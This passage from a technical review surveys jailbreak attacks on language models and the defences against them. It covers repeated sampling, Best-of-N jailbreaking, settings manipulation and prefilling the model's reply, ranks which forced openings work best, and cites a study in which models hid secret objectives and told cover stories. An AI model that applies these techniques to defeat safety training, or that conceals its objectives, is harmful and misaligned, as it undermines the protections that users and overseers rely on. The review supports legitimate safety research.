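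A higher temperature doesn't always produce more compliance, though. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. The full compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at the highest temperature, 1.0. Larsen suggests that some of those replies were too incoherent to count as answers. Inconsistency did rise with temperature. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests that received different verdicts across the five seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.0.

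### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If each try has a probability p of drawing a compliant reply, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of N tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success in 69 tries and about a 63% chance in 100. A judge's false positives accumulate in the same way, so a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed tries as successes has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 failed tries.

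| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The formula fails if the tries are not independent. At temperature 0, the model gives nearly the same reply every time, so repeating the query adds little. Tries within one conversation also affect each other, because the model reads its earlier refusals. An API caller can avoid this by starting each try with an empty history.

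Attempts can also depend on each other because they share a prompt wording. Suppose one wording in ten gives a 10% chance of compliance and the other nine give none, so the average chance is 1%. An attacker who tries 100 different wordings once each succeeds about 63% of the time. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times succeeds about 10% of the time, because nine wordings in ten never work. *Escaping Alignment* therefore treats the number of wordings and the number of replies to each as separate budgets.

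Averages over many requests can mislead in the same way. If half the requests in a test have a 2% chance per try and the rest have none, the average is again 1%. But 100 tries per request succeed on about 43% of the requests, rather than the 63% expected if every request had a 1% chance per try.

### Changing the settings as an attack

In 2023 Huang and colleagues showed that changing settings such as temperature could alone greatly increase the share of harmful replies from safety-trained open models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) repeated the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack succeeded on 84.3% of the requests in MaliciousInstruct, the collection Huang and colleagues used, and on 54.9% of those in another collection, HEx-PHI. Without an attack, the paper reported a harmful reply rate of 1.5% for the model.

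More recent open models resist jailbreaks better, but not completely. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, including models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. The researchers took the prompts that each model refused at temperature 0 and sampled ten replies to each at temperature 2.0. On average, 91.9% of these replies were coherent refusals. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten replies was coherent and did not refuse. Not all of these replies were harmful, because the test also included harmless prompts that models sometimes refuse by mistake.

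These figures also show that the simple formula can overestimate the success of repeated queries. If every reply had an 8.1% chance of not being a refusal, ten tries would produce at least one non-refusal for 57% of prompts. The real figures were much lower, partly because the non-refusals were concentrated in certain prompts and partly because some of them were incoherent.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

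*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) presents a general attack based on repeated queries. The method randomly changes the spelling and capitalization of a request, sends the altered version once, and has GPT-4o grade the reply. It repeats this with new changes until a reply is graded harmful or it reaches its limit on attempts. The changes leave the request readable, and the method does not use earlier results to choose new ones.

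The researchers tried each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. They reviewed every apparent success by hand but used a fairly lenient standard, counting a reply if it contained relevant information, even if it was incomplete.

| Model | One try, unaltered request | 100 tries | 500 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 41% | 68% | 78% |
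| GPT-4o | – | 50% | 56% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | – | 24% | 50% |

A dash means the paper's main text gives no figure. The other targets were Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two systems with added defences. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests against the defended system that used a training method called circuit breaking. Running 100 tries per request on GPT-4o cost $9.

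Most of Best-of-N's success came from altering the prompts. With 500 tries, it succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as resending the original request at temperature 1, depending on the model. At temperature 0, resending the original barely helped. Best-of-N still worked at temperature 0 because the altered prompts supplied most of the randomness that the temperature would otherwise have provided, though its success rate fell by between 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

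The successful prompts often failed when the researchers sent them again. At temperature 1, they produced a harmful reply 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers also found no pattern in which changes to the prompts worked.

All these models are now old. In a discussion of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* on the forum LessWrong, the researchers also reported a success rate of 69.2% after 3,000 tries on o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, compared with nearly 90% on GPT-4o mini. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the text version on GPT-4.1 mini, released in 2025. After 1,000 tries, it succeeded on 93% of requests according to one automated judge and 89% according to another. There appears to be no published test on a closed model released in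 2026.

### How success grows with the number of tries

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many tries halves the left-hand side, so the new success rate is the square root of the old one. Successive tenfold increases would raise a rate of 25% to 50%, then 71%, then 84%. Using the first 1,000 tries, the researchers predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

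If every request had the same chance per try, success would approach 100% much faster than this. The slower growth arises because requests differ. The easy ones give in early, and later tries go to the hard ones. Feng and colleagues model this by assuming that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. They then extend a small test of n tries to a larger number N:

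ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

The constant α describes how common very resistant requests are. With α = 0.4, for example, a success rate of 60% after 100 tries implies about 84% after 1,000. In tests with three attacks on two models, these forecasts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Putting each request's observed success rate into the simple formula gave an average error of 12 points, because that approach treats a request that failed all 100 tries as impossible to jailbreak, even though each try may have a small chance of success.

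*Escaping Alignment* disputes the power law, arguing that b drifts as N grows. It replaces the law with a model that has five fitted numbers and includes temperature. When fitted to at most 100 wordings per request, this model predicted the results for 10,000 wordings on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The choice between the two has little effect on forecasts that extend N by a factor of ten, but it could matter a great deal for a determined attacker who can make a million tries.

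### Why one refusal is weak evidence

Many safety tests send each request once, often at temperature 0 or the default settings, and report the share refused. This measures typical behaviour and can miss the rare replies an attacker is looking for. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Llama 2-7B complied with none of 50 harmful requests when each was sent once. The researchers then sent each unaltered request 100 times at temperature 0.8, the default in the software they used. A model-based judge found at least one harmful reply for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand found one for roughly 42%. A keyword judge, which also counts nonsense, reported 100%.

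If a model refuses 100 times in a row, its true chance of complying could still be about 3% per try, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would comply at least once in another 100 tries about 95% of the time.

Repeated-sampling evaluations draw many replies to each request and report how the chance of success grows with the number of tries. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that most of the increase came from moving from a small to a moderate number of samples, so a useful test doesn't need a very large number. Larsen recommends only one sample at temperature 0 and three at low temperatures. That may be enough to identify a model's usual response, but three samples would miss a reply that the model gives 1% of the time in 97% of tests.

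Repeated sampling can also strengthen other attacks. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) tested five attacks that optimize a prompt, including GCG, and used part of the computation to draw more replies. This raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same total computation and changed which models looked safest.

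A provider faces the same problem even without a determined attacker, since its users together send an enormous number of requests. For n different queries with chances p₁ to pₙ, the probability of at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a harmful response, a million queries have a 63% chance of eliciting at least one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from the queries in a small test that are most likely to elicit harmful responses. They score each query by that likelihood, fit a line to the ten highest scores, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. To limit the computation needed, they mostly calculated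 the chances from log probabilities instead of by sampling. Outside researchers can do the same only if the API returns log probabilities.

### Limits, monitoring and training

Rate limits reduce N. If a provider allowed ten tries a day, a reply with a 1% chance per try would have a 9.6% chance of appearing on the first day but about a 50% chance of appearing within a week. A limit this strict for all users would be impractical for legitimate applications such as the headline sorter.

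A provider could instead count only suspicious requests on each account. If a safety classifier flags half of an attacker's tries and the provider suspends the account after five flags, the attacker gets about ten tries per account. As with stateful detection, extra accounts and false alarms would weaken this defence. No one seems to have published measurements of how well rate limits or account monitoring work against repeated sampling.

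Classifiers can also lower p directly by blocking harmful replies. If a classifier misses 1% of them at random, a 1% chance of success per try becomes 0.01%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is only about 1%. The classifier helps less if it always misses the same kinds of reply. Hughes and colleagues expected classifiers to slow the growth in success significantly but had not yet tested this. *LIAR* (2024), which proposes a rival attack, argues that a perplexity filter would easily catch Best-of-N's altered text prompts. The filter would miss a normally written request that an attacker resends unchanged, as it would a handwritten jailbreak.

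Training can make refusals more reliable when sampling settings change. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. The success rate of an attack that varies sampling settings fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct and from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI.

Howard and colleagues alter how the provider's software generates the reply, without changing the model. The software first generates a few tokens at temperature 0. If they begin a refusal, it completes and returns that refusal. Otherwise, it discards them and samples normally. This raised the share of refusals that persisted at temperature 2.0 from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts. It works only on prompts that the model would refuse at temperature 0, and Best-of-N can find altered prompts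 that the model wouldn't refuse. Removing sampling settings, as some providers have done for newer models, has the same limitation, because an attacker can still change the prompt and try again.

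## Writing the start of the model's reply

With prefilling, the attacker writes the word of agreement that a suffix search tries to get the model to produce, and often the rest of the opening sentence. On some models, one query is enough for the attack to succeed.

### The ordinary use

Developers prefill replies to control their form. The newspaper's headline sorter needs an answer that software can read, but a chat model may begin with a friendly sentence that the software cannot parse. If the developer starts the reply with an opening brace, the model will most likely continue with the rest of a data object. Prefilling can also fix the columns of a table or the language of a translation. Unlike an output schema, it does not guarantee that the rest of the reply will keep the intended form.

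Andriushchenko and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic's API supported prefilling but that most others, including OpenAI's, did not. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) reports that several companies that host open models also offer it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) can prefill by editing the text that the chat template produces.

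Writing the start of the model's reply can skip a refusal, just as it can skip a friendly opening sentence, because both usually come first.

### Why the attack needs no search

Normally a model draws every token of its reply from the distribution

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens it has already written. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, describe prefilling as a change to the first k of those tokens. The attacker supplies ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and the first token that the model chooses comes from

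P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The request and the model are the same as before. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote the earlier tokens.

As described earlier for suffix searches, the chance of a harmful reply is a·h + (1 − a)·g. Random search raises a, the probability that the reply begins with an agreeing word. Prefilling sets a to 1, so the chance of a harmful reply becomes h, the probability that a reply with that opening goes on to comply.

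Suppose the newspaper's chatbot opens with "Sure" 1% of the time when someone asks for a limerick. If 90% of those replies contain a limerick and none of the others do, an ordinary request succeeds 0.9% of the time, and the user would need 77 tries for an even chance of getting at least one limerick. Prefilling "Sure" raises the success rate to 90%, because it has the same effect as sampling repeatedly and discarding every reply that opens differently.

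For a single request, the two methods are exactly equivalent. Averages over several requests can mislead, however, because the requests that a model sometimes agrees to are also the easy ones. Suppose half the users ask for a limerick and half ask for an epic:

| Request | Opens with "Sure" | Complies after "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Limerick | 1.9% | 95% |
| Epic | 0.1% | 10% |

On average, 1% of replies open with "Sure", and about 91% of those comply, because nearly all of them are limericks. But prefilling "Sure" on every request succeeds only 52.5% of the time, because the epics then count as much as the limericks.

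### From simple agreement to half a sentence

*Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of opening on Llama-2 and Vicuna chat models. The first was a sentence agreeing to the request. The second added a few words of the answer and stopped mid-sentence, which the researchers expected would make it harder for the model to switch to refusing. A version of Llama-2 without safety training wrote the second kind after seeing 15 examples.

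The test used 485 AdvBench requests. The safety classifier Llama Guard judged the replies, and one of the researchers also rated those from Llama-2-7B.

| Model and judge | No prefilling | Agreement | Agreement and half a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, human | 0.4% | 35% | 91% |
| Llama-2-7B, Llama Guard | 0% | About 20% | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B, Llama Guard | 0% | 23% | 51% |
| Vicuna-7B, Llama Guard | 6% | 85% | 86% |
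| Vicuna-13B, Llama Guard | 1% | 85% | 86% |

Simple agreement was enough on Vicuna, which had weaker safety training, but on Llama-2 the extra half-sentence more than doubled the success rate. Each opening took about a second to generate, while Vega and colleagues estimated that optimizing a suffix takes one to two hours per request.

Small changes in the layout of the opening sentence can matter as much as its wording. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested three versions of the same agreeing sentence, which differed mainly in punctuation and formatting, on 100 AdvBench requests. On Qwen3-8B, the plain version succeeded on 61% of requests and another version on 98%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best single version succeeded on 77%, and at least one of the three succeeded on 90%. On Gemma-7B, the three versions together succeeded on only 22%.

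The researchers suggest that a model is more likely to reject an opening unlike its usual style. None of the three models naturally began replies with "Sure", even for harmless requests. The researchers recommend testing defences against a range of openings, because a model that resists the standard one may still accept another.

### Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-known results on a commercial API come from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who combined prefilling with their handwritten template. They split the template between the system prompt and the user's message, and began the model's reply with a sentence agreeing to the request. This succeeded on all 50 requests for every model they tested from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4 as the judge.

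Prefilling made the clearest difference on Claude 3 Opus, where the template had never succeeded, either alone or with a transferred suffix. On Claude 2.0, the template alone had already succeeded on 92% of requests, so prefilling could add little. Prefilling on Claude 2.0 needed up to 10 restarts per request, far fewer than on Claude 2.1, where the result also includes the judge's false positives.

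These models are old, and providers have since restricted prefilling. There is little evidence on later closed models. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis cite a 2025 paper by Yakai Li and colleagues that reports success rates above 99% for adaptive prefilling on several models, including closed models that allowed prefilling.

### The largest test on open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models from six developers. Their main dataset, ClearHarm, has 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A Gemma model with its refusals removed wrote most of the openings, with five versions of each kind for each request.

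Two safety classifiers rated the replies without access to the prefilled text. A reply counted as a success only if both rated it strongly harmful, but a kind of opening succeeded on a request if any of its five versions worked. For comparison, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without prefilling, to match the number of tries with prefilling (23 kinds of opening with five versions each).

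Generic agreement was among the least effective kinds of opening. Agreement that named the request, as in the tests on Llama-2 and Claude described above, worked better, but not as well as more elaborate openings. The table gives average success rates across six large models.

| Kind of opening | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitates internal system messages or policies | 73.7% |
| Refers to invented research on the subject | 67.5% |
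| Suggests that a series of instructions is already under way | 67.3% |
| Agrees and names the request | 47.1% |
| Agrees in general terms | 19.6% |

Openings that named the subject did consistently better than generic ones. Openings that disrupted the text, for example by reversing it or inserting emojis, did badly on every model.

Results also varied by model. The best single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and more than 90% of requests to DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. With all 23 kinds available, success approached 100% on each of these models. The Thinking version of Qwen3-Next was the most resistant, with success rates of about 32% for the best kind and 75% with all 23 available.

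Some of these models resisted harmful requests only weakly even without prefilling. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of requests when the researchers just repeated each one 115 times. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more consistently without prefilling, so their results are better evidence of its effect.

Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the larger models were more vulnerable. The researchers conclude that training matters more than size, though Vega and colleagues had found Llama-2-13B somewhat more resistant than the 7B version.

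### Combining prefilling with optimization

*Sockpuppetting* also tests whether a computer can find a better opening than a person would write. The researchers used GCG, the gradient-based search described earlier, but put the optimized string at the start of the assistant's reply instead of at the end of the user's message. They optimized each string on 25 requests at once and tested it on 100 others.

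The most effective version optimized a one-token string, then repeatedly added a token and optimized again until the string was ten tokens long. It succeeded on 71% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, 64 percentage points more than standard GCG in the user's message. On Gemma-7B, it succeeded on 31%, compared with 22% for the three handwritten openings, although the two tests used different requests. On Llama and Qwen, the handwritten openings did better.

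Part of the improvement over GCG came from changing the target sentence rather than from the new position. With the same target, ordinary GCG matched or nearly matched the new attack on Llama and Gemma. The position still made a clear difference only on Qwen.

The optimized attack took about 119 hours of processor time for the three models, compared with about seven for all the experiments with handwritten openings. It also requires the model's weights, so an API caller could use it only by optimizing a string on an open model and trying it on the target, which the researchers did not test. They consider the handwritten openings the more pressing threat.

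### Models that reason before they answer

Special tokens mark where a reasoning model's intermediate steps begin and end. Someone who controls the whole sequence can prefill the reasoning, the answer or both.

Struppek and colleagues mainly prefilled the reasoning. When an attack succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking or the Qwen3 models, almost all the harmful content usually appeared in the reasoning, and the model often refused in its answer. They counted these replies as successes because the reasoning tended to contain organized instructions or code. Counting them makes sense for open-weight models, where the attacker can read the reasoning. If an API hides the reasoning, as OpenAI's does, the caller would see only the refusal.

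GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, behaved differently. When the researchers prefilled its reasoning, it usually explained why the request was not allowed and then refused. Together, the 23 kinds of opening succeeded on only 25% of requests to the 120-billion-parameter version. But when the researchers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the answer, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on both versions. Most of the models' resistance therefore seems to have depended on reasoning before answering.

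Skipping the reasoning doesn't work on every model. Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next largely ignored a marker meant to end their reasoning early. Skipping it can also make a model less capable. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of problems in a mathematics test, but its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points with most prefilled openings and no reasoning. The researchers point out that this loss may not matter for harmful requests that ask only for facts.

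They also wrote openings for particular models. GPT-OSS often begins with a short safety assessment, so they prefilled an assessment that declared the request safe. This opening succeeded on 92.2% of requests, produced longer replies than the other openings and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points. A similar opening raised success on Qwen3-Next Thinking from about 32% to 54.8%. Ending the reasoning soon after the opening raised it further, to 83.8%.

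Reasoning gives a model another chance to detect that a request is harmful, but an attacker who can write the reasoning can also write its conclusion. This protection is probably stronger on an API where callers cannot write the reasoning, though Struppek and colleagues tested only open-weight models.

### A prefilled reply and a prefilled earlier turn

Many APIs that don't allow prefilling still let the caller invent earlier assistant turns, which usually gives weaker control. An invented turn may make the model more likely to agree, but the model still generates the first token of its next reply itself. In the equation above, an invented turn can raise *a*, while prefilling the current reply sets it to 1.

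A direct comparison comes from research on a different problem, how to make a model reveal a secret. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave models hidden objectives in four simulated tasks and told them to keep the objectives secret. In one task, for example, the model had to book flights for visitors while secretly favouring a more expensive airline. After each run, the researchers questioned the model about it ten times and counted how many of three details about the objective it revealed in at least half of the interrogations.

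| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No prefilling | Up to 40% | 0% |
| Prefilled earlier turn | Up to 71% | 0% |
| Prefilled reply | 100% | Not available |

"Up to" refers to the highest result among the four tasks. The prefilled reply was clearly stronger on Claude, but the comparison is imperfect because the two texts differed. The earlier turn contained only an admission that the model had a secret objective, while the prefilled reply also began the sentence that would state it. Li and colleagues warn that the result partly reflects Claude's greater tendency to disclose and may not apply to other models. The experiment also measured disclosure, not harmful answers.

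Even the stronger method could not guarantee a true answer. When the researchers gave Claude a harmless cover story, the share of real details it revealed fell by 40% to 48% in three of the four tasks. Claude often completed the prefilled sentence with the cover story and gave true answers only in the last part of the interrogation.

### Where the attack fails

Some models accept the opening and then refuse. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis saw this most often on Gemma-7B, which would write something close to the agreeing sentence and then break off, sometimes without regard for whether the text made sense. Qwen3-8B did it least, which fits its much higher success rates. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, measured how many refusals survive a short agreeing opening:

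| Model | Refusals without prefilling | Refusals with prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 100% | 15% |

A late refusal helps only if it comes before the harmful content. Vega and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if the model gave substantial instructions and then advised against following them, but not if it began to answer and stopped almost at once. Developers can train models to refuse sooner. *INSEP* (2026), for example, trains refusal after 86 different openings that agree to the request and tests it on other openings.

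Other replies comply but are of little use. Vega and colleagues found that some successful attacks on Llama-2 produced only very general or possibly incorrect information, and that getting a good harmful answer seemed much harder than getting any harmful answer. The newer study by Struppek and colleagues suggests that quality depends on the model. They compared prefilled replies with replies from "abliterated" copies, whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, and had GPT-5.2 choose the clearer and more complete reply. It chose the prefilled reply in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but the abliterated copy's reply in 92.2% of cases for Qwen3-Next Thinking and 85.8% for Qwen3-Next Instruct. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the replies were factually correct.

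Safety classifiers can stop the attack even when the model complies. Prefilling leaves the user's message unchanged, so a classifier that reads only that message gives the same result with or without prefilling. Kwon points out that this protection covers only attacks on the reply. It might not hold for the attack on Claude, which also added a template to the prompt.

A classifier that checks the model's output reads the harmful text itself. Struppek and colleagues counted a reply as a success only when two such classifiers both judged it harmful, so a provider that ran either one on finished replies could probably have blocked most of those successes. The researchers did not test this defence or measure how many harmless replies it would have blocked by mistake. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis argue that filters offer limited protection against prefilling, but they rely on another paper for this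 and tested no filters themselves.

When Llama-2-7B's replies began with the half-sentence openings, the output classifier Llama Guard missed about 34% of those that the human rater considered harmful. Vega and colleagues think it relied too heavily on apologies and stock refusal phrases. In one case, the model added warnings to a long harmful reply, and Llama Guard classified the reply as safe.

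## Why a forced opening defeats refusal, and how training can change that

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues offer an explanation of why prefilling works. They argue that refusals depend on the first few tokens of a reply, because refusal training mostly changes those tokens, and that later in the reply the model behaves much as it would have without that training. They call this shallow safety alignment.

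### Where refusal training acts

The researchers compared two versions of the same model: the base model, which has had only the first round of training, and the aligned model, which has also had safety training. They gave both a harmful request x and a fixed harmful answer y. At each position k in the answer, they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

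Dₖ = Σᵥ p_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) · log [p_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)]

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every token, and large if the aligned model assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

Take the newspaper's chatbot that declines to write poems, and suppose that at each point it can only refuse or carry on with a limerick. With invented probabilities, the divergence might look like this:

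| Position | Base model refuses | Chatbot refuses | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 10% | 99% | 2.2 |
| After an agreeing sentence | 2% | 5% | 0.02 |

Qi and colleagues measured the divergence on 330 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, using answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

The aligned models also tended to open their refusals with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

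To see how much those words matter, the researchers reversed the prefilling attack and gave the base models the start of a refusal. The table shows the share of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

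When their responses started with the longest of these openings, the base models looked almost as safe as the aligned ones, though they had no safety training. They had presumably learned from ordinary text that instructions rarely follow such a sentence. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its measured effect by teaching the model how to begin its responses.

### Why training stops at the opening

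The probability of a complete answer is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂, …, yₙ | x, y₁)

If training lowers the first factor from one in ten to one in a million, the whole answer becomes 100,000 times less likely, even if the second factor stays the same. Prefilling removes the first factor. In the notation used earlier for suffix searches, refusal training lowers a, the chance of an agreeing opening, but may barely change h, the chance that such an opening leads to a harmful reply.

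Ordinary training does little to lower h. When people write example replies, they don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes replies the model wrote itself, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning to penalize.

The effect of prefilling on Llama-2-7B-Chat fits this account. The share of harmful replies rose from near zero to 42.1% when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer. Supplying 40 tokens raised it only to 57.0%.

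An experiment on fine-tuning (further training on new examples) provides stronger evidence. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. The researchers then repeated the attack with a penalty for changing the model's probabilities, which was much stronger for the first five tokens than for the rest. After full training runs, the attack succeeded 4.6% of the time with the penalty and 88.9% without it. Because protecting mainly the first five tokens preserved so much of the model's refusal behaviour, the result suggests that this behaviour is concentrated at the start of the reply.

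### Training a model to change course

The remedy is to show the model what it never sees in ordinary training, a reply that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Qi and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Collect 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal.
2. Half the time, cut the harmful answer off after 1 to 100 tokens and use it as the start of the reply. The other half of the time, leave the start empty.
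3. Train the model to write the refusal from that point.
4. Mix in harmless requests with the original model's own answers, so that its ordinary behaviour changes as little as possible.

The training minimizes

0.2 × E[−log p(r | x, y₁, …, yₖ)] + 0.8 × E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

where E is an average over examples, r is the refusal, k is the number of harmful tokens supplied, and x′ and y′ are a harmless request and its answer.

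For the newspaper's chatbot, a training reply might read "Here is a limerick. There once was a cat I can't write poems." The switch to a refusal mid-sentence makes no sense, so neither human writers nor the model would produce such an example on their own.

The researchers applied this training to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training. The table shows attack success rates before and after.

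| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens prefilled | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens prefilled | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The same training also greatly reduced the success of attacks that vary the sampling settings. The divergence from the base model rose at later positions, so the training deepened refusal as intended.

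The retraining made the model slightly less useful on the one measure reported. In AlpacaEval, where a judge compares two models' answers to ordinary requests, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The retrained model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

Other kinds of training can also deepen refusal. Kumar and colleagues ordered their training examples from easy to hard, then measured how strongly their models suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with standard training. Small reductions compound over many tokens, so making each token of a particular 100-token answer 5% less likely would make the whole answer only 0.6% as likely as before.

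### Newer training against forced openings

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, train a model to respond to a request in the same way with and without a forced opening. They first record the original model's probabilities for the first token of its reply, which for a harmful request usually favour a refusal. They then add a forced opening and train the model to give those same probabilities at every position within it:

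Loss = (1/n) Σₜ KL(p, qₜ)

Here p is the recorded distribution, qₜ is the new model's prediction at position t, and n is the number of positions. The model learns to predict the start of a refusal wherever the opening stops. A small extra term trains it on ordinary refusals.

The training data paired ClearHarm requests with the 23 kinds of opening from the study by Struppek and colleagues. The test used 50 pairs of AdvBench requests and openings and measured how much prefilling increased the rate of compliance. That increase fell from 52 percentage points before training to zero afterwards on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 36 to zero on Gemma-3-27B.

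Even if every attack in a test of 50 failed, the true success rate could be nearly 6% at 95% confidence. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 59.4% to 58.6%. But MMLU doesn't test whether the model would still continue harmless openings, such as the brace that the newspaper's developer supplies.

Gautam and colleagues also tried to make the model's internal states consistent instead of its output probabilities. Two such methods failed, and with one of them the increase in compliance on Gemma grew from 36 to 80 points. Both methods compared internal states at the tokens of the request, which come before the opening. A language model processes text from left to right, so the opening cannot affect those states, and the training had nothing to correct.

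*INSEP* is closer to the 2024 remedy. It mainly aims to protect open-weight models from abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove refusals, but part of its training addresses prefilling. For each harmful request, it picks one of 86 agreeing openings at random and trains the model to follow that opening with the original model's refusal. The test used different openings in two layouts, one ending in a colon and a line break and the other turning the request into a title.

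On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score under prefilling fell from 0.101 to 0.022, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model refused 6.4% of harmless requests, up from 5.1%, and its MMLU score hardly changed. The starting score was low, so this was not a severe test. A rival method that trains against disturbances to the model's internal states reached 0.002 without training specifically on openings, though more of its replies were incoherent or evasive.

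### Restoring refusal while the model writes

A provider can also intervene while the model is running, without retraining it. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) used the Jacobian lens, which relates a model's internal states to words in its vocabulary, to track two signals. One was linked to refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the other to harm words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous".

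Both signals weakened as the model read a forced opening. By the end of the opening, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, but the harm signal remained above that level. The model still contained information that the request was harmful, even though it was no longer likely to refuse.

J-Anchor uses the signals from just before the opening to restore the refusal:

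1. It reads both signals at the token that marks the assistant's role, before any text that the attacker supplied. The scores are in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests.
2. If neither signal is strong enough, it leaves the model alone.
3. Otherwise, it sets a target for the refusal signal by multiplying the larger score by a constant, which is 2 or 3 depending on the model.
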